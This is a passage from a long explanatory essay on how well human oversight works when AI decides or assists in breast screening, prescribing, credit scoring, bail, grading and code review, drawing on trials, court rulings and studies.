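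In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they have used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals, insurers and suppliers to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Such laws could protect a doctor who followed a wrong answer, but they would probably do little for the radiologists in these experiments, who were in trouble because the AI had been right.

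## AI that decides how much of a doctor's attention a case gets

The doctors in those experiments saw every case and chose how much weight to give the AI's answer. Other schemes use AI earlier, to decide how many doctors look at a case, or whether any do. This is gatekeeping, where a machine decides whether a case is let through, refused or sent to a person. It can spare doctors from having to combine the AI's judgment with their own, which they often did badly. But if the machine wrongly lets a case through, there may be nobody to catch the mistake.

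Breast screening is the best-studied example. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although nearly all the scans are normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes understaffed programmes in which radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported version worked:

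1. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were supposed to reveal these marks only after reading the scan themselves.
4. The AI flagged roughly the top 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for more tests unless the flag was obviously wrong.

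Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, so more than nine in ten had a single reader. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the last row of the results, which took two more years to collect.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
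| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase detection, so the gain probably came from the AI's marks and scores. Radiologists could see each scan's score, which Hernström and colleagues hoped would make them more alert on high-scoring scans and less prone to false alarms on low-scoring ones. The trial tested the marks, the scores and the AI's choice of which scans got a second reader together, so it can't show what that choice would do alone.

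Radiologists also often overruled the AI, recalling only 39% of the women in its top category despite their instructions. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls.

Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI. The results are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal of ruling out a 20% increase but did not show a reduction.

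Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) in the AI group, so it rises with every extra cancer found, even a harmless one. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may well have helped. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive cancer did not increase.

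Invasive lobular cancers were an exception. Radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and a system that works better on average could still work worse for one kind of patient.

MASAI used one AI system and one make of scanner in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports an average AUC of 0.89 for AI working alone, but its predicted range for a new study is 0.73 to 0.96. A programme copying the Swedish triage method therefore has to test it on its own scans first.

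### Scans that no person reads

A radiologist read every scan in MASAI. Some researchers want to let AI clear low-risk scans without anyone reading them. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, with 31,301 women compared this approach with standard double reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, compared with roughly one in MASAI.

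ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every scan in the Córdoba trial was read by the AI and also went through standard double reading. This protected the women and showed which cancers the AI would have missed. But because the same women went through both strategies, the trial can't show whether clearing scans without a human reader leads to more interval cancers.

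The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD offers some support for relying on the AI's reading. Two radiologists found 250 cancers among 55,581 women, and the AI as sole reader would have found 246. Healthcare in Europe reports that the AI's reading would have led to 861 recalls, compared with 1,629 for the two radiologists. But radiologists still met to decide which of the women flagged by the AI to recall, so the AI did not work entirely alone.

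Routine use may be close. Blake (2026) says in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that a certificate issued in September allows software from the company Vara to report on normal breast scans in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. The certificate lets Vara sell the software but doesn't oblige any screening programme to use it that way, and Germany's programme requires two radiologists. Denmark's Capital Region has used AI as the first reader for its whole low-risk group since May 2022, an arrangement closer to Sweden's.

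Researchers have studied the same idea for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* finds that, on average, AI could clear about 42% of X-rays by itself and had a sensitivity of 97.8%. The share it cleared ranged from 15% to almost all, depending largely on how ill the patients were.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a programme takes 100,000 scans a year, in which two radiologists would find 600 cancers. Each reading takes two minutes, within the one to three minutes that the Danish radiologist Ilse Vejborg (2026) gives for the Capital Region. The programme can let the AI clear the lowest-scoring 50% or 70% of scans, or have one radiologist read the lowest 70%. The numbers are illustrative.

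| Arrangement | Readings saved | Hours saved | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the lowest 50% | 100,000 | 3,333 | 6 |
| Nobody reads the lowest 70% | 140,000 | 4,667 | 18 |
| One radiologist reads the lowest 70% | 70,000 | 2,333 | 6 |

At the lower threshold, the programme saves about 560 hours of reading for each cancer it misses. Raising the threshold saves only about 110 hours for each additional missed cancer, because the next 20,000 scans contain twice as many cancers as the first 50,000.

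Results vary between programmes. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which AI triage could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* covers an older simulation in which clearing the 70% of mammograms that AI scored lowest missed 0.3% of cancers, and clearing the lowest 80% missed 2.6%.

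If a single radiologist would find 12 of the 18 cancers in the lowest 70% of scans, as assumed in the third row, then having nobody read the lowest 50% is as safe as having one person read the lowest 70%. It also saves 1,000 more hours. Requiring a person to see every scan is therefore not always safer. Someone reading the lowest 50% would have to go through 50,000 scans to find six cancers, and if Bainbridge is right about vigilance, they might miss some of those.

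Missed cancers are also hard to detect afterwards. If radiologists re-read a random 2% of the 70,000 scans cleared at the higher threshold, or 1,400 scans, they would find a cancer about once every three years. Counting interval cancers in a cancer registry would work better, but it is slow. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026.

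### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot program in Utah gives an AI authority much faster. In October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

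The doctor's role shrinks at each stage. For the first 100 patients, the doctor sees the decision in time to stop a bad prescription. From the 101st, the patient may already be using the treatment when the doctor sees the decision. After the 500th, no doctor sees most of the decisions.

Utah had already let an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes how a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. The AI can renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's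 *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

Suppose the doctor finds nothing wrong with the first *n* prescriptions. If each one has the same chance *p* of being harmful, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is approximately

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

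The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians treat this value as a 95% upper bound on the rate of harm. The last column of the table shows how easily a system that harms one patient in 1,000 could pass the test.

| Clean cases | Upper 95% bound | Chance of a clean run if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
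| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If 5% of a system's prescriptions were harmful, a doctor who reviewed 100 cases and recognised every bad prescription would almost certainly see at least one. But even 500 cases with no harm found can't rule out a harm that affects one patient in 200. These calculations also assume that later patients resemble the first ones and that the harm is visible when the doctor looks. A review on the first day would miss a skin reaction that appears two weeks later.

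The short list of treatments therefore probably does more for safety than the 500 reviews. The reviews can't show that serious mistakes are rarer than about one in 170, but the list limits how serious a mistake can be. Renewals of psychiatric drugs carry more risk, and 250 clean cases in a drug class are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2%.

After the handover, a doctor who checks a random tenth of prescriptions will catch about one in every ten harmful ones that go out. If more prescriptions go out, the doctor will catch the first harmful one sooner, but the share caught will stay the same. Rare harms are more likely to come to light if patients can easily report them and somebody counts the reports.

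### A more accurate diagnostician, with simulated patients

Supporters of autonomy can point to diagnosis, where AI now does much better than doctors in tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October. Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the doctors, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

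These results also answer some criticism of an earlier version. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of cases from the journal, while doctors solved about 20%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

If the AI and the doctors made independent errors on the hard cases, then when only one of them was right, it would be the AI about nine times out of ten. Asking a generalist to approve the AI's diagnoses would then be much like asking Bainbridge's operator to approve the computer's decisions, and letting the AI decide would usually be more accurate.

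But a simulated patient gives clear answers, never forgets a symptom and can't leave before the test results arrive. Nobody has to notice that the patient is grey and sweating, and an unnecessary biopsy does no harm. The journal cases were also written up because they had an interesting diagnosis, whereas many people who see a doctor have something minor or nothing wrong. The results are a good reason to let the AI suggest diagnoses to a doctor who has examined the patient. Before it could decide alone, researchers would need to track what happened to real patients, including those it sent home.

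### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tried using AI in a way that keeps a clinician on every case. As a clinician writes up a visit, the AI reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem, yellow is a suggestion, and red is a warning the clinician has to look at before moving on. The clinician has already made a judgment by the time the signal appears, and still makes the decision.

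When the AI misses a problem in this arrangement, the patient is usually no worse off than without it, as long as clinicians do not start to rely on the green signal and check their own work less. In breast screening, by contrast, a wrongly low score can mean that a woman's mammogram does not get a second reader.

Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in 2025. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI. These error rates don't measure whether patients get better. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) covers a newer trial that examined patient outcomes.

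Whether the AI helps patients recover is much harder to settle, because most people who visit a clinic recover anyway. Suppose 4% of patients fail to recover without the AI and 3.5% with it. A trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily find no clear benefit even if the AI prevented one bad outcome in eight.

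### Handing over a gate and taking it back

England began a much larger breast screening trial in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial, called EDITH, is planned to include 660,000 women. Two people will read some of the women's scans, as usual. AI will replace the second reader for others, and the rest will go through AI triage similar to MASAI's. At least one person will read every scan.

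The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), defines success in advance as at least one extra cancer found and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women. MASAI's 1.5 extra recalls per 1,000 would meet that limit, but Córdoba's seven would not. Setting such limits beforehand makes it harder to excuse a bad result later. Utah's pilots could do the same by stating how many rejected prescriptions would send the AI back to the previous stage.

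EDITH also starts in stages. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a short period at each centre when two people read the scans as usual while the AI also analyses them. This lets staff check that the AI works on their equipment before they remove a reader.

A gate also needs a safe fallback for when the AI gives no answer. In MASAI, the AI failed to score 368 scans, and the rule was to give such scans the usual double reading. EDITH will do the same for women whose scans the AI can't read, for example because of breast implants. In both trials, a missing score brings more human attention, whereas FirstEnergy's operators took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

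AI triage is harder to withdraw after years of use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can adjust a rule for one product only for a limited, supervised period, and the renewal agreement it signed runs for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Ending a prescription pilot sends patients back to doctors who were seeing most of them anyway. But a screening programme that had to abandon the Swedish method would need about 80% more readings from its radiologists. If it had left posts unfilled, or if its radiologists had lost some of their skill, it might not be able to go back. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that EDITH will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists, and a programme that relies on AI would still need enough of them to manage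 without it.

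## Credit scores, bail scores and the law on human decisions

In England's screening trial, at least one person will read every scan, but a bank can refuse an online loan application without anyone looking at it. European law restricts such refusals, and when it allows them, it usually gives the applicant the right to have a person intervene. This right is worth having if that person decides better than the machine or offers something the machine can't.

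### A refused loan and the score behind it

The leading case on automated refusals is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the CJEU, the EU's highest court. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay based on the past behaviour of people who share certain characteristics with them.

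OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded that as a trade secret. It also said the lenders made the actual decisions.

That last point mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article applies when three conditions hold:

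- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision is "based solely on automated processing".
- It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender decided. The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The third condition depended on what lenders did with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

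The GDPR entitles people like OQ to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court also noted that if only the lender made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA would not have to give that information and the lender generally would not have it.

Article 22 is a ban in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it. It has three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under each exception, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German rule covered the use of scores but not their production.

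The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends heavily on the factual finding about refusals. The same SCHUFA calculation could count as a decision for one bank but not for another. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, and another refuses 60% after its staff have looked at each file. Article 22 probably protects the first bank's applicants from SCHUFA's score, but it may not protect the second bank's. The court did not say what percentage of refusals is high enough for Article 22 to apply.

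A lender that wanted to avoid the article could therefore ask its staff to override the score more often. The law would then treat the staff as the decision-makers, whether or not their overrides made sense.

### Later rulings and a proposed change

Courts have examined whether human review was more than a formality. In April 2023, a few months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the claims of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

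In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on the kind of trade secret claim that had obstructed OQ, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the applicant had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but supplying a complex formula would not. An agency that claims a trade secret has to show the information it wants to protect to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

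The article itself may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One amendment would have made clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban.

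An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped the change, according to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its final position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing wording still applies for now.

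### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Unlike Article 22, which is about when a machine may decide alone, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about the people who supervise it. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the industry federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). AI that marks students' work can also be high-risk.

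The companies that develop such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
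- intervene or stop it safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who can see that a refusal is wrong but lacks the authority to change it would not qualify.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them that June. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

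Article 14 does more than require a human in the loop, and several items on its list match problems in the earlier cases, such as FirstEnergy's operators being unable to tell that their alarms had failed. But Article 14 requires only that people can oversee the system, not evidence that they catch its mistakes. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that regulation can guarantee people the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should. It proposes requiring overseers to demonstrate that ability.

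### Judges who overrule a bail score

Bail decisions are a good test of human review because judges have full authority to overrule the score and often do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. The law required judges to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They could not consider guilt or punishment.

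Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A score of 6 for a new arrest produced a recommendation to detain, and about 16% of cases received that recommendation. The judges overruled 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

It is hard to tell whether the overrides helped, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge can also have few released defendants who misbehave simply because she releases few people. Angelova and colleagues addressed both problems in two steps.

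The first was to estimate how people would behave if the court released everyone below a given score. Judges got their cases more or less by chance, so each saw a similar mix of defendants. To use invented figures, suppose that judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct from 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending that trend to 100% suggests a rate of 16% for the whole group. The study repeated this reasoning for many cut-offs.

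The second step was to compare each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, those defendants were compared with the 85% whom the score ranked safest. The test therefore measured how well judges chose whom to release, regardless of how lenient they were.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Only the 10% mentioned earlier did better than the score.

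The judges in that successful minority were not more experienced, and they resembled the others in demographics and politics. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the score about as often as the other judges and for similar-looking defendants. The difference seems to lie in how they used facts that the score left out:

| | Judges who beat the score | Judges who did worse |
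|---|---|---|
| Said they gave more weight to | Mental health, substance abuse and financial resources | Demographic factors such as race |
| Conditions for release | More often treatment or counselling | More often a cash payment |
| After another defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release | Less likely to overreact | Detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct |

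The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that court staff had added to the report. All of these judges had novel evidence, and most would have decided better without it, which is a problem for Lange's view that such evidence is a reason to withhold deference.

The study's estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones, even with an average of about 600 cases each, so a court couldn't use them to decide which judges may overrule the score. It could more realistically teach all its judges which extra facts are worth considering, or require a written reason for each override and check which reasons lead to good outcomes.

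The judges also had little chance to learn anything beyond the report. They usually decided from it before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. The results are therefore strong evidence about judges who decide from a file, but less so about those who have time to listen.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers gave the judge a risk score in randomly chosen bail cases. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. When the judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation, the recommendation tended to be harsher.

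The two results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their comparison did not penalize a score for being too strict. The Wisconsin comparison used the recommendations as they were. A score can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still recommend cash bail for too many of them if the threshold is too low. The right threshold depends on how many unnecessary detentions a community will accept to prevent one missed court date or new crime, and ranking defendants accurately does not settle that.

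### Teachers who left a harsh grade standing

Bail judges have to predict the future, so their mistakes are partly understandable. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier task. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist marking each of five answers as right or wrong. The grade was always wrong, because the work had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. Each grade was randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or from an AI.

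The teachers then gave their own grade. The table shows how far those grades were from the correct one, on average:

| | Labelled as a colleague's grade | Labelled as an AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Work deserved 8 | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Work deserved 2 | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the grade came from an AI. The raw difference was 14%, and Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, location and other characteristics. When the grade was too generous, believing it came from an AI made no significant difference, though that estimate is imprecise.

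The AI label accounts for only a small part of the problem. The suggested grade was 3 points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it were still 1.39 points off, even with the checklist in front of them. They seem to have stayed close to whatever number they saw first. No group graded the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done on their own.

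It is also unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues think a strict AI seemed more competent, so teachers trusted its grade. But on average the teachers rated the AI as less competent than a human colleague, even when it was strict. They gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so some may have been justifying the grades they chose.

One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, concludes in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." This is a problem for Article 14's provision on staying aware of automation bias, because these teachers were already wary of AI grading, and many said so in the survey. The effect was clearest among younger, better-educated and more technically confident teachers, whom a school would probably choose as overseers, although the differences between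 groups are uncertain.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, concluded that laws like these rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make it easier to adopt flawed systems and harder to hold anyone responsible for them.

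His first objection draws partly on his own research. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, describes a 2019 experiment in which he and Yiling Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendation were more accurate than those who did not, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm.

The second objection is that a promise of human review can help a flawed score get adopted and then shift blame for its mistakes onto the judge. Suppose a city wants to buy a risk score that nobody outside the supplier can inspect. Critics say it may be biased or wrong, and the city replies that a judge will always make the final decision. That reply may end the argument, even though nobody has checked whether judges can spot the score's mistakes. If the score later contributes to a bad decision, the city and the supplier can say that the judge was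 free to ignore it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of a risk score whose workings were a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such scores as long as judges still decided the sentence themselves and the scores came with written warnings about their limits.

Green would reverse the order. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it. Without evidence that oversight works, the agency could not offer it as the answer to the algorithm's flaws.

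One possible reply is that Green asks more of algorithms than of the people they would replace. Nobody required evidence that the 62 bail judges could predict misconduct, and most of them were worse at it than a simple score. While an agency gathers evidence, defendants who might have gone home stay in jail. Green's rule can accommodate this objection if the agency may cite the failings of its current decisions in its case, but a slow approval process would still favour whatever the agency does now.

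Another difficulty is that few agencies could repeat the bail study, which needed tens of thousands of cases and a city that happened to assign them by chance. They could instead copy the teachers' experiment by mixing 100 files with known errors into reviewers' normal work and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would show quickly and cheaply whether the review is only a formality, but not whether reviewers add useful knowledge of their own. Agencies would need to repeat the test, because reviewers may become less careful after months of mostly correct answers.

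The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without thinking about what the person is for. But they identify roles besides correcting errors, such as justifying a decision, protecting someone's dignity or taking responsibility. Someone who is bad at catching errors might still fill another role well. Lawmakers should specify which role they want the person to fill and provide what it requires.

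### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

Article 22 reflects several of these purposes, since it lets people state their view and contest a decision as well as get a person involved. The teachers in Greece had similar concerns. About three in four of the comments expressing reservations about AI grading concerned its inability to take account of individual circumstances, such as illness or trouble at home. One teacher asked how to grade a girl who would be "married off at 12" if she had to repeat a year, a question that a more accurate grading system would not answer.

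**Being heard.** People tend to accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they have had a chance to speak. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students rated a process as fairer when they could give their opinion, even after the decision, when it could not change anything. This is a reason to let people speak, but it also means an institution could use a pointless conversation to make a bad process feel fair. A human decision does not guarantee a hearing, since the bail defendants had a human judge who had usually decided before they appeared on the screen.

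**An explanation** depends less on having a person decide. A lender's software can show an applicant that the loan would have gone through with €4,000 less debt, which is the kind of answer the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A loan officer's explanation might be more sympathetic but less accurate, since people often don't know what swayed them. OQ's problem was that SCHUFA would not tell her what it knew, and a human reviewer at the bank could not have told her either.

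**Contesting the decision.** Here a person has a real advantage, because someone who challenges a decision often brings facts that the system never had. That makes reviewing complaints a different task from approving every case. Suppose a lender's system refuses 10,000 people a year and 500 of those refusals are mistakes. The lender can pay for about 333 hours of review:

| | Files reviewed | Time per file | Mistakes among them |
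|---|---|---|---|
| Review every refusal | 10,000 | 2 minutes | 500 (5%) |
| Review only contested refusals | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 300 (30%) |

The numbers are invented. In the second arrangement, the reviewer has ten times as long for each file, the applicant's explanation of what is wrong, and a good reason to expect mistakes. Its weakness is that 200 wrongly refused people never complain. They may not know they can, or may assume the computer was right. A lender could reduce that number by stating in the refusal letter which facts it used and how to correct them. The reviewer also has to look at something other than the original score, because if OQ's file contained a mistake, a reviewer who read the same file would only repeat it.

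People harmed by a wrong decision may want someone to justify it, put it right and accept the consequences. That person needs enough knowledge and authority to have acted differently, much as the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires. A clerk with two minutes per file lacks both, and the manager who chose the system and set that time limit is a better candidate.

Machines can also change people's decisions by changing who gets blamed. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that judges felt safer releasing someone when they could point to the recommendation if things went wrong. The radiologists were in a similar position, because jurors treated them more harshly for missing what an AI had found.

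If judges had been detaining harmless people to avoid a scandal, being able to point to a score when a release goes wrong could lead to better decisions. But if the score is too lenient, the same cover makes it easier for judges to release people they should detain. A court can limit that risk by making a named official responsible for the score's error rate and cutoff, while judges remain responsible for how they weigh the facts a defendant presents.

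## Code and proofs too long for people to read

A loan reviewer can read a whole file in twenty minutes, but many software companies now get AI-written code faster than their staff can read it. In November 2026, mathematicians received an AI-written proof 17 million lines long. Reading it at 100 lines an hour would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. Nobody could explain all of it within a day, but by then the mathematicians were sure it was correct, and surer than a company can usually be about a few hundred lines of its own code.

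### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

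The average rose from 21.2 changes per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute an increase of roughly 50% to the developers' own use of AI and can't tell what caused the rest. The total number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by giving the work to automated reviewers:

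| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it reveals little about how well anyone reviewed the code. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. In this invented example, review gets much worse and the share of reverts stays the same:

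| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious defect | 100 | 200 |
| Defects caught in review | 40 | 40 |
| Defects released | 60 | 160 |
| Changes later reverted | 30 (3%) | 60 (3%) |
| Defects still in the product | 30 | 100 |

The share may also have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught everything that people used to catch. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones.

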